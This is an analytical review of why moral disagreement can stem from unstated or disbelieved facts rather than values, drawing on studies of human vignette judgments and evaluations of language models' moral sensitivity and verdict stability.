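Philosophers have asked how much moral disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on the non-moral facts. The answer matters to moral realists, who hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. If well-informed and reasonable people would still disagree, realists have to explain why some of them are mistaken.

The American philosopher Richard Brandt looked for an answer by studying the moral views of the Hopi in Arizona in the 1940s. As Ragsdale explains, he accepted Duncker's condition that a difference in values is basic only if both sides attach the same meaning to what they are judging. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, kept them on strings as toys, and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. Hopi adults saw little wrong with this, but Brandt thought most white Americans would think it wrong.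 He looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death. He found none and concluded that the disagreement was probably basic.

In 1997, Michele Moody-Adams objected that Brandt had not shown that the act had the same situational meaning for him and for the Hopi. There might have been a relevant belief that he never thought to ask about. This is a fair criticism of his fieldwork, but it doesn't work as a general argument. No interviewer can ask about every belief. If an undiscovered one were always enough to explain a disagreement, no evidence could ever count in favour of a basic difference in values, and the claim that moral disagreement is all about facts would be untestable.

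John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) proposed checking, for each disagreement, whether it has an explanation other than a difference in values. They called such explanations *defusing*. For example, people may disagree about a non-moral fact, or one side may be reasoning badly or protecting its own interests. Doris and Plakias's main case was the "culture of honor" that Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen described in the American South. Nisbett and Cohen sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man. The man had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, then challenged him to a fight. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North. When the applicant's crime was stealing cars, there was no such difference.

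All the employers who received a given letter had the same account of events, and Doris and Plakias doubted that a dispute about non-moral facts explained the different replies. Duncker might have disagreed, because a Southern employer may believe that a man who ignores such a taunt loses his standing and invites further attacks. That is a factual belief, and it may be true in some places. Because this explanation depends on a particular belief, researchers could test it by asking employers about the belief and checking whether the regional difference disappears among those who agree about it.

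Full agreement on the facts is much harder to reach in public controversies. In *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) describe disagreements, such as those over abortion or pandemic lockdowns, that persist even when everyone means well and has plenty of time. These disputes often have a strong factual component too, and Lyreskog and colleagues think that identifying it can show where research would help. But some of the facts concern the distant past or the future and may be impossible to settle in practice, and the parties may distrust each other's sources. And a claim like "the Covid-19 lockdowns were an overreaction" is phrased as a fact, but whether people accept it depends partly on how they weigh freedom against public health.

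## What a short case description leaves out

Some facts in a public controversy are hard to establish, but the facts missing from a vignette often don't exist, because somebody invented the case and wrote only a sentence or two. A vignette is *underspecified* when it leaves out facts that would change the verdict if the judge knew them. Every description leaves out nearly everything, and most omissions are harmless. The vignette about Dana omits both her son's hair colour and her reason for reading his messages, but only the missing reason makes it underspecified.

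Whether an omission matters depends partly on the judge's value weights. If a longer description put the chance of danger at 0.3, above Ruth's threshold but below Karl's, only Ruth would change her verdict.

*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the circumstances of an act can affect how people judge it. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios for each of six acts, including stealing and euthanasia, and asked 101 people whether they would blame the person, support the person or stay neutral. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. About 59 percent of the answers supported the farmer and 18 percent blamed him. The description leaves out whether the stranger was armed. The researchers also used a language model to extract features from their scenarios, and their worked example lists "Armed attacker" as a feature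 of this one. Either the label adds a weapon to the stranger or it refers to the farmer as the attacker, and the description is too short to tell which.

### The assumption of good intentions

Vignettes omit intention more often than any other fact, and people fill it in predictably. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) proposed in *Presumed Innocent?* that when an act has both a good and a bad effect, observers assume the person wanted the good one unless they learn otherwise. They call this assumption a *good intention prior*.

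Their first experiment used a runaway train that is about to kill five people. A man called Hank throws a switch that sends the train down a side track, which saves the five but kills one person there. Hank could have wanted to save the five and regretted the one death, or he could have wanted the one person dead. The researchers randomly gave each of 169 readers one of three versions, which stated no intention, a good one or a bad one. Readers judged whether throwing the switch was morally permissible and chose whether Hank did it to save the five or to kill the one.

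People could infer Hank's motive from the number of people on each track, since a man who wanted deaths would have left the switch alone. A second experiment therefore put one person on the main track and five on the side track.

| Stated intention | Five saved, one killed: inferred good intention | Five saved, one killed: permissible | One saved, five killed: inferred good intention | One saved, five killed: permissible |
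|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 71.7% | 94.7% | 29.8% |
| Good | 98.1% | 77.8% | 98.0% | 35.3% |
| Bad | 32.7% | 49.1% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Readers told nothing about Hank's intention answered almost exactly like those told it was good. This remained true when his act killed four more people than it saved, so the readers told nothing weren't inferring his intention from the number of deaths. Most of them still condemned that act, which shows that a good intention isn't enough for approval.

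In the first experiment, approval was 22.6 percentage points lower when the story gave Hank a bad intention than when it gave none. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the groups should have held similar values on average, and the gap comes from what they believed about Hank. In the second experiment, the gap was 12.3 points and statistically inconclusive, perhaps because so few people approved in any version.

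The same mechanism can lead two judges to disagree even when they read the same description. Suppose both think a parent may read a child's messages out of worry but not out of nosiness. One assumes Dana was worried and finds her conduct acceptable, while the other assumes she was nosy and finds it wrong. They share the same values, and probably neither notices making an assumption. A model whose default assumptions differed from most people's would disagree with them in this way across many cases. This is a real possibility, because Wu and Dreher found that models and people attributed different motives to the same physician.

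The Knobe effect seems to suggest the opposite, since people readily say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Levine and colleagues reply that the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment, which tells readers about his attitude, while Hank's story doesn't include that kind of information about Hank. The effect is also much weaker when researchers ask about the chairman's "intention" than when they ask whether he acted "intentionally".

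In a third experiment, preschool children heard about a girl who puts up a gate to block a squirrel. The gate saves five children's cookies but sends the squirrel to eat a sixth child's. When the story gave no intention, 66 percent said that she didn't make the sixth child sad on purpose, compared with 60 percent when her intention was good and 14 percent when it was bad. The assumption of good intent therefore appears early, but most of these children lived in one fairly safe county in New Jersey, and the researchers note that people who see more deliberate harm may assume something different.

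The adult readers had to choose one of two explanations. They could not answer that Hank wanted both outcomes or that they couldn't tell, so 98 percent doesn't mean that they were nearly certain.

The table also shows that, of the 55 readers in the first experiment whose story gave Hank a bad intention, 18 did not accept this plainly stated fact and answered that he threw the switch to save the five. If those 18 approved of the act at the same rate as readers who learned nothing about his intention, then only about 38 percent of the other 37 approved, and the effect of a bad intention is larger than it appears in the table.

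### Readers who don't believe the story

Vignettes about runaway trolleys usually state that pulling the switch, or pushing a man off a footbridge, will save five people. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, found that people's beliefs about the outcomes differed between a dilemma resembling the switch case and one resembling the footbridge case, and that these beliefs were associated with their choices. Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, also found across seven studies with 968 participants that people replaced the stated outcomes with their own expectations, even when the text was explicit.

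*Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed figures. In its first study, 84 people made choices in 18 dilemmas and estimated the probability of each stated outcome. Only 13.6 percent of the answers treated it as certain that the five would survive if the one person died. The average estimate of that probability was 83.6 percent for the switch dilemma and 68.5 percent for the footbridge, where readers may well doubt that one body can stop a trolley. The share who thought the sacrifice morally better was 55 percent for the switch and 24 percent for the footbridge. Across the 18 dilemmas, people who thought the rescue more likely to succeed were more willing to make the sacrifice.

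People might have chosen first and then adjusted their estimates to justify the choice. To check, the researchers repeated four dilemmas with an added option that nearly everyone should prefer, such as a ventilation lockdown that keeps toxic fumes from spreading. Anyone who takes that option has no reason to defend either original option. The estimates did not change significantly, but the same people answered both versions and may have repeated their answers.

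In a second study, with 272 people, half read that the outcomes "will" happen and half read that they had a "100% chance" of happening. Endorsement of the sacrifice was higher with "100% chance" in all seven dilemmas for which the paper gives results, evidently because many readers take "will" as a forecast. Endorsement was 82 percent rather than 78 for the switch, and 43 percent rather than 35.5 for the footbridge.

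Readers can also refuse to believe that an act was harmless. The best-known example is Jonathan Haidt's story of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt and his colleagues interviewed 31 students, and only 20 percent approved at first. Approval rose to 32 percent after an interviewer pointed out that nobody had suffered, and many of the rest admitted that they couldn't explain their objection. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and took it as evidence that moral verdicts come from feeling rather than reasons.

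Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had a good reason, which was that they didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The claim that the pair would keep their secret averaged 83, the claim that their relationship would not suffer averaged 25, and the claim that nobody would face bad consequences averaged 20.

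The researchers then repeated Haidt's interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. None of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their verdict, but 17 gave up at least one of their reasons. Fifteen of those who disapproved accepted the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by Haidt's criteria. Yet all 21 said at the end that they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressed to answer as if no harm could follow.

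A third study surveyed 53 students twice, several weeks apart. Those who doubted that the relationship would survive intact were much more likely to have disapproved in the earlier survey (a correlation of 0.60), and disgust didn't predict disapproval once the analysis included such beliefs. Only 14 students both accepted that the act was harmless and held that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of them had disapproved, and after follow-up interviews only one still disapproved without a reason.

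These studies used small samples of students. Royzman and colleagues also concede that people who already consider an act wrong may come to expect harm from it, as Liu and Ditto found with capital punishment. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* cite evidence that a distracting task makes people more dumbfounded without changing their verdicts. This evidence fits either side of the debate, since distraction could also make it harder to put a good reason into words.

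### Why disbelief looks like a difference in values

A researcher who writes a vignette knows what facts it states and normally assumes that every reader accepts them. If two readers then give different verdicts, the facts seem to be the same for both, so only their values seem to explain the difference.

The estimates that Shou and colleagues collected show how this can mislead. In both trolley cases as written, acting saves four lives on balance, five minus one. If the five live or die together, the average estimates imply an expected saving of about 2.4 lives for the switch and 1.4 for the footbridge. A reader who holds those average beliefs, and who thinks killing one person is justified only if it saves at least two lives on balance, will pull the switch but refuse to push the man. A researcher who assumes she expected to save four lives in both cases will conclude that she has a special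 objection to pushing, when she actually applied the same rule both times and expected pushing to save fewer lives.

Many people probably do have a special objection to pushing. The kind of dilemma still predicted choices after the researchers accounted for all four probability estimates. Even with a stated certainty of 100 percent, endorsement was 39 points lower for the footbridge than for the switch. Some readers may have doubted the 100 percent too, so we can't assume that the whole gap comes from values.

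The story of Julie and Mark misleads in the same way. If the act was harmless, disapproval must rest on something other than harm, such as a concern with purity. But a student who disapproves because they expect the relationship to suffer is objecting to harm. Value differences also matter, since 42 percent of the students in the third study held that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it hurts nobody.

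All these experiments tested people. If a model took every stated outcome at face value, it would look more willing than people to sacrifice one person for five, even if it gave each life the same weight as they did.

### Generating the missing facts

Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* that language models could supply the facts that a short description omits. They started with common judgments of everyday acts, such as that setting a fire is dangerous, and generated contexts that make each act more or less acceptable. Setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue, and less acceptable in revenge or in a field of dry grass, where it may get out of control.

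The researchers first used GPT-3, a model that was large for its time, to write contexts. They trained a filter on human ratings to discard poor ones, then trained a much smaller model, Flan-T5, on the rest. Flan-T5 wrote new contexts, which the researchers filtered and used for the next round of training. The final collection has 578,000 contexts for 115,000 acts, and people judged 85.9 percent of a sample of the contexts valid. The filter was important because people accepted only about 56 percent of GPT-3's unfiltered contexts in tests.

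The collection includes 266,000 contexts that make an act more acceptable and 312,000 that make it less so, which suggests that short descriptions of everyday acts usually leave out facts that affect how acceptable the act is. It also shows that a model can produce a relevant fact on request, but not whether a model detects when such a fact is missing or what it assumes in its place.

### The same dilemma told differently

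Retelling a case and checking whether the verdict changes can show what a model assumes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* with 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts were at least 1,000 characters long, so they left out less than a typical vignette. Four models, all since superseded, judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. They could also answer that they needed more information.

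Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the point of view, one of them by turning the narrator into "the main person". The other six were persuasion edits, which inserted a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post. The last column of the table shows how often those three runs did not all give the same verdict.

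| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Self-disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat self-disagreement, which ranged from 4 to 13 percent, as a noise floor and conclude that the effect of surface edits falls within it. That holds for DeepSeek and Qwen but not for GPT-4.1 or Claude. The comparison also sets the noise floor too high, because a model has three chances to be inconsistent in three runs but only one chance to flip on a rewrite. A model that gives a stray verdict in one of every hundred runs will do so in about three of every hundred sets of three runs. For a model that varies between two verdicts, the fair baseline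 is between a third and two-thirds of the figure in the last column. Surface edits therefore probably have a small real effect, while changes in point of view have a large one by any of these measures.

### Inferred context or instability?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat the narrator's perspective as a cue and, when it changes, infer a different social context, which this report calls a different construal. Alternatively, the models may simply be unstable, so that any sufficiently large rewrite would change their verdicts unpredictably.

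When surface edits changed the models' verdicts, the changes went about equally in all directions. Changes in point of view made verdicts that blamed one side less common and verdicts that blamed everyone or no one more common. Random variation alone doesn't explain this shift, so something in the rewrites was influencing the models.

The change of narrator probably wasn't the main reason verdicts flipped. One of the two point-of-view rewrites kept the first person, removed every trace of Reddit, and replaced the forum's usual question with "Am I at fault?" It still flipped 21.3 percent of verdicts. The third-person version flipped only slightly more, 27.3 percent. Both versions also changed the answer labels, so the models judged who was at fault or in the wrong instead of who was "the asshole". These are different questions, because a person can be insufferable while being entirely in the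 right. Some of the flips may therefore be verbal in Chalmers's sense.

Some rewrites may also have changed the facts. In one of the paper's examples, the narrator's ex lends or gives her a gaming chair because she needs one, and tells her after the break-up to keep it. In the third-person version, as the paper prints it, a partner gives the main person a chair and says to keep it. This version omits her need and the timing, and the timing matters a good deal to whose chair it is. At least three of the four models changed their verdict. Two reviewers who checked 100 rewrites agreed that all preserved the core conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. The researchers acknowledge that a change of perspective can make intentions more or less salient.

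The persuasion edits provide better evidence that models infer unstated facts. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic". The edit didn't change what he did to his girlfriend, but it removed his self-doubt, and a reader could reasonably infer that he is more controlling than he first seemed. Across all the posts, self-justification of this kind increased the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

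Even here the inference is a guess, because the study didn't ask the models what they believed about intentions or relationships before and after a rewrite. It also didn't collect human verdicts on the rewritten posts. If people would change their verdicts on the same posts, the models may be responding sensibly to real differences between the two versions.

A final experiment changed only the prompt. The researchers took 1,200 original and rewritten posts and asked for the verdict either before the explanation, as in the main study, or after it. They also tried putting the instructions in the system message, which developers use for standing instructions, and giving the post with no instructions. The abstract reports identical verdicts across three prompt formats in only 35.7 percent of cases. That figure appears to include the format without instructions, where another model had to extract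 one of the five verdicts from free-form advice and its choice often differed from that of human raters. Across the three formats with instructions, 35.2 percent of verdicts on unaltered posts changed, so about 65 percent stayed the same.

These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts, which overrepresents the borderline cases where models blame everyone or no one. Some of the effects are still striking. Moving the instructions to the system message changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts, and removing the instructions reduced the four models' share of verdicts against the narrator from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, were also inconsistent, flipping 19.4 percent of verdicts on the same sample.

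None of these changes to the prompt added or removed a fact about the people in the post, so a systematic change in verdict is weak evidence of a change in construal. The point-of-view results need further tests before they can be interpreted that way. When a researcher compares a model's verdict on a neutral third-person summary with Reddit users' verdicts on the original post, some of the disagreement may come from the summary.

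## Which facts a judge notices

A judge can understand and accept a fact in a case description but never think about it when reaching a verdict. Suppose a longer version of the Dana vignette mentions that the messages came from a group chat with four friends. Two people read it, and both use the model's original figures, which give a score of 1.0 in Dana's favour. One realises that Dana also read the friends' messages. She counts 0.3 against Dana for each friend's loss of privacy, whether or not the son was in danger, so the score falls by 1.2 to −0.2 and she concludes that Dana was wrong. The other doesn't think of the friends and finds Dana's conduct acceptable.

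Both people accept the same text, and they may have the same values. If asked, the second person would say that Dana had read the friends' messages, and he might also put each friend's loss at 0.3. But he failed to notice a *morally relevant feature*, a fact that counts as a reason for or against a verdict. A judge who knows a fact still has to notice it before weighing it.

This step is hard to measure by asking questions. Both people would give the same answers about the danger to the son and the harm of a needless intrusion. A question that mentions the friends would reveal the difference, but it would also make the second person notice them.

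### Is a failure to notice about facts or values?

A natural test is to remind the judge of the overlooked fact. If the second person changes his verdict once he thinks of the friends, he had construed the case incompletely. If he replies that the friends' privacy doesn't matter, the disagreement is about values.

Some lapses clearly don't reflect a lack of concern. Murray, Murray and colleagues, in *Responsibility for Forgetting*, describe a man in Springfield, Missouri, who was heating cooking oil when he stepped outside to check on something. He remembered the oil only after it ignited, and the fire did about $57,000 of damage. He surely knew that hot oil can catch fire, and nobody would conclude that he cared little about his kitchen. This case counts against the view that what people notice always reflects what they value.

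Other lapses are difficult for the opposite view. Imagine a manager who always remembers which meeting times suit the directors but never which suit the cleaners. Whenever someone points this out, he apologises and moves the meeting. The reminder test classifies each lapse as a matter of construal, yet after the tenth it is hard to believe that he gives the cleaners' time the same weight as the directors'.

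It seems best to treat a single failure to notice a fact as a matter of construal, because a judge can't weigh a fact without noticing it, and to treat a one-sided pattern of such failures as evidence about values. This evidence is weaker for language models. A model may repeatedly omit a group because the people who wrote its training text rarely mentioned that group in similar situations, yet still give the group full weight when a prompt mentions it.

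### Five tasks for people and models

*Discerning What Matters* compared people and models on noticing and weighing separately. Its six models, all since superseded, were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Each person or model read a case, imagined advising the main character, and completed five tasks:

1. List up to five morally relevant features.
2. Divide 100 points among them according to importance.
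3. Give a reason why each feature matters.
4. Say what the character should do.
5. Name any other information that would be relevant.

The first experiment used 12 published vignettes. In one, a technology reviewer must decide whether to criticise a product that could harm its users. The researchers collected four to six answers to each vignette from members of the public and kept the best one. For each model, they kept the first answer it generated. A separate group of 590 people then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each task.

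To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. It gives every competitor a score such that the difference between two scores determines how often one beats the other:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(B − A))

The researchers set the score of the human answers at 0. A model with a score of 0.33 would therefore beat the human answer in 58 percent of comparisons, and one with a score of −0.35 would beat it in 41 percent.

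For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 unpublished cases, removed morally loaded language and included irrelevant details. In one, Ethan, a volunteer for a cat rescue, inspects a possible foster home. The text mentions the warm weather, his height, a passing train, barking dogs, and three thin children in threadbare clothes who try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The question is what, if anything, he should do next. A good answer depends on realising that the children may need help, which the text never states. This time 586 people compared the answers, which included some by professional philosophers.

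The table shows the results for the first task, noticing relevant features. Each percentage is the chance that a rater would prefer the model's answer to the human one, with the Bradley-Terry score in brackets.

| Model | Published vignettes | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% (0.33) | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% (0.24) | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% (0.17) | 47% (−0.14) |
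| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% (0.14) | 41% (−0.35) |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% (−0.21) |

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three of the six models were worse than people at noticing relevant features. Claude and Gemini also scored below people on weighting, at −0.34 and −0.17. But they divided points among features they had listed themselves, so these scores may partly reflect their failure to notice relevant features. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest giving everyone the same inputs at each stage. No model differed clearly from people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. The philosophers did no better than the public on any task.

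The fifth task was to notice what a text lacks. On the published vignettes, DeepSeek, Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini all did better than people, with scores between 0.16 and 0.22. On the new cases, only Gemini beat people, even though it was among the three models that were worse at noticing what the text contained. These models supplied missing facts on request rather than detecting them unprompted, as did the models that Rao and colleagues used to generate contexts.

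It isn't clear why the models did worse on the new cases. The scores are relative to the human answers in the same experiment, so a model's score would also fall if people wrote better answers to the new cases. The new cases also weren't in the models' training data and didn't contain loaded words, and either difference could matter as much as the irrelevant details. Most raters in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada, while most in the second lived in the United Kingdom.

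The researchers also note that raters may have responded to differences in style between human and model answers, and that the design could not show whether skill at one task correlates with skill at another. Selecting the best human answers made the comparison harder for the models. The differences are modest, since even Claude's list would beat the human one in about four of ten comparisons.

### How vignettes flag what matters

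*Discerning What Matters* describes five ways vignettes show readers what matters. Writers keep only the details whose moral importance is obvious, and they describe them with words such as "steal", "lie" or "save". They present the case as a dilemma, usually with a forced choice at the end. They leave out anything that might distract, such as the weather, the décor or brand names. Finally, readers expect a writer to mention only what is relevant, so the presence of a detail suggests that it matters.

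That expectation makes errors on the new cases harder to interpret. In one case, a man called Nguyen has to decide whether to honor his grandmother's request to have her life support switched off. The text includes the details that he is gay and that she has blue hair. A judge who lists his sexuality as relevant may be bad at telling what matters, or may reasonably assume the writer mentioned it for a reason, perhaps because it affects how the relatives he consults will treat him. The new cases also keep some of the usual cues. Nearly all of them end by explicitly asking what the character should do, so the reader at least knows there is a decision to make.

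### Irrelevant detail and newer models

Some of the same researchers later tested newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then repeated each case, adding either an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details within the case, or an unrelated earlier conversation.

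The additions often changed how many features a model listed. To check whether the content changed too, the researchers used an embedding model, which converts texts into numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the similarities. The averages for the eight models were between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases, so the models seem to have listed much the same things with and without the distractions. Qwen2.5 0.5B, a far smaller model used as a check, had several results close to or below the level for unrelated cases.

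This is good evidence that irrelevant material no longer distracts strong models, but weaker evidence that they notice everything important, because an average can hide a serious omission. If nine features out of ten have a match of 0.86 and the tenth, perhaps the only one about the children in Ethan's case, has a best match of only 0.61, the average is still 0.835. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model that gave the same generic list every time would get a perfect score. There was no human comparison, and the researchers had favoured cases whose wording most clearly signalled a moral issue, which kept one of the flags that the 2025 experiment had removed.

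### Listing considerations and giving advice

A model may have noticed a feature of a dilemma that its answer doesn't mention, because good advice leaves out minor points. This matters for *MoReBench*, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, describing what good reasoning about it would include or avoid. Each criterion has a weight, from −3 for a critically harmful element to +3 for a critically important one. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and each one met raises or lowers the answer's score according to its weight.

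The largest group of criteria, about 39 percent, concerns identifying relevant considerations. In their written reasoning, the 14 models in the original 2025 study satisfied between 32 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 69 percent (Qwen3-235B) of these criteria. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't mention the patients.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that such scores are unfair to the models because the philosophers were listing considerations while the models were writing open-ended analyses. They gave models the philosophers' task of writing criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, and used the same automated judge to check how many of the philosophers' points the models listed. The table compares these lists with the same models' open answers. Both columns give more credit for points the philosophers considered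 more important.

| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's list | Score of the model's open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

So part of the apparent gap between models and philosophers comes from the task. The original study hints at this too. When experts deliberately wrote high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 dilemmas, the answers averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Good human answers evidently also omit many of the listed considerations.

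But an instruction to list every consideration also makes a model search for them, so it measures which ones the model can find when it looks, while the open answer measures which ones it mentions. What a model notices without prompting is probably somewhere between the two. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, captured nearly as many points as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the relevant moral knowledge. But the test may also be lenient, since a criterion written by a model resembles a philosopher's criterion in form and may be easier to match than a passage of advice.

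Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the philosophers' criteria. The instructions had asked for criteria that most good answers would meet, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 44 percent of the criteria too specific and rewrote them. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Rewriting a criterion was fair if it had required a particular line of argument, but less so if the rewrite removed a detail that a careful judge should have noticed. For example, if a criterion about patients were reworded to cover "the people affected", an answer that never mentioned the patients could still meet it.

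*Position*, a paper from August 2026, describes a wider problem with such tests, which can only check for features their designers anticipated. Its review of existing benchmarks gives MoReBench partial credit for testing whether models pick out what matters, and gives several others none. The paper also points out that nobody has a unified computational account of how people identify relevant features, so researchers have no general method to copy.

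Zhu and Lazar's comparison shows how much a fixed list can miss. They compared philosophers' criteria with those of 11 models on 100 dilemmas, chosen because the philosophers seemed to have the most points that models lacked. Across all the comparisons, 5,748 criteria appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 only in the philosophers'. Many of the models' extra criteria were about how to present an analysis, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and not about features of the case. The two sides were nearly even on consequences, harms and benefits, with 878 criteria found only in the models' lists and 917 only in the philosophers'. The philosophers more often added effects on careers, reputations and institutions, while the models more often added deception and threats to dignity. Differences like these could lead a model and a person with the same values to different verdicts.

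### Prompts that ask about stakeholders

If models omit people they could easily have named, a simple instruction should help. Cooper and Velásquez tested this in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) on 100 everyday dilemmas with GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. With an ordinary instruction to think step by step, between 15 and 31 percent of the models' answers named at most one person or group with a stake in the decision. For example, when a dilemma concerned a project manager whose key team member had fallen seriously ill, GPT-5.4 nano's answer under this instruction mentioned only the team member.

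In an alternative prompt, the researchers told the model to reason in the form of a story. The model had to introduce a protagonist, list everyone with a stake in the decision, work out how each option would affect them, state what remained uncertain, and only then decide. The share of answers naming at most one stakeholder fell to between 0 and 1.2 percent. In the project manager's case, GPT-5.4 nano now also mentioned the rest of the team, the customers and the manager's superior.

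This improvement doesn't require the story format. A longer version of the ordinary prompt, which told the model to explore "every relevant perspective", reduced the rate to between 0 and 3 percent. The story prompt still led three of the four models to name clearly more stakeholders. When the researchers removed only the instruction to list stakeholders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named fewer of them, but its discussion of consequences and uncertainty hardly changed. So the models seem to have been able to identify the people they left out when the prompt asked for them.

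The remedy made answers five to seven times as long as ordinary ones, and on the two Claude models the extra length accounted for the whole increase in stakeholders named. A model that has to fill in a list may also invent people, which changes the facts of the case instead of drawing attention to them. Since Cooper and Velásquez used no human raters, their results can't show whether a model that names more stakeholders reaches verdicts closer to people's.

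A researcher could test whether people and models disagree because they notice different stakeholders by giving both the same list and checking whether their verdicts move closer together. The list would have to include some people with little at stake, because readers tend to assume that anyone listed matters, and that assumption could change their verdicts even if they had overlooked no one.

### Why a cited value doesn't show a weight

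Reading judges' explanations is another way to find out what they have in mind. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, with 51,776 human judgments and the reasons people gave. They gave rewritten versions of the dilemmas to ten models, including GPT-4o mini, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then used a language model to identify the values in each explanation, and grouped the results into 60 values, such as autonomy, honesty and care.

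The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all the values they cited, while people's top ten made up only 35.2 percent of theirs. Nine values were on both lists, so the models mostly cited values that were also popular with people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' citations and 5.5 percent of people's. People cited some values more often than the models did, including inclusivity, communication and child welfare.

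Models may notice a narrower range of considerations than people do, but these figures don't show how much an individual notices. They compare repeated answers from a model with judgments from a crowd of commenters with different concerns, an average of 32 judgments per dilemma. A single commenter might cite as few values as a single answer from a model.

They show even less about value weights. In the original Dana case, the model would probably cite the son's safety, because that supports its verdict, while Ruth and Karl would cite his privacy. Counting citations would therefore group Ruth with Karl, even though she shares the model's weights and not Karl's. People tend to cite whatever favours their conclusion, whether that conclusion comes from their beliefs or their weights.

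Knowing that someone cares about a value is not enough to predict their verdict. *Position* uses harm as an example. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, whereas a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent. Both could cite harm in every explanation and still disagree about what to do.

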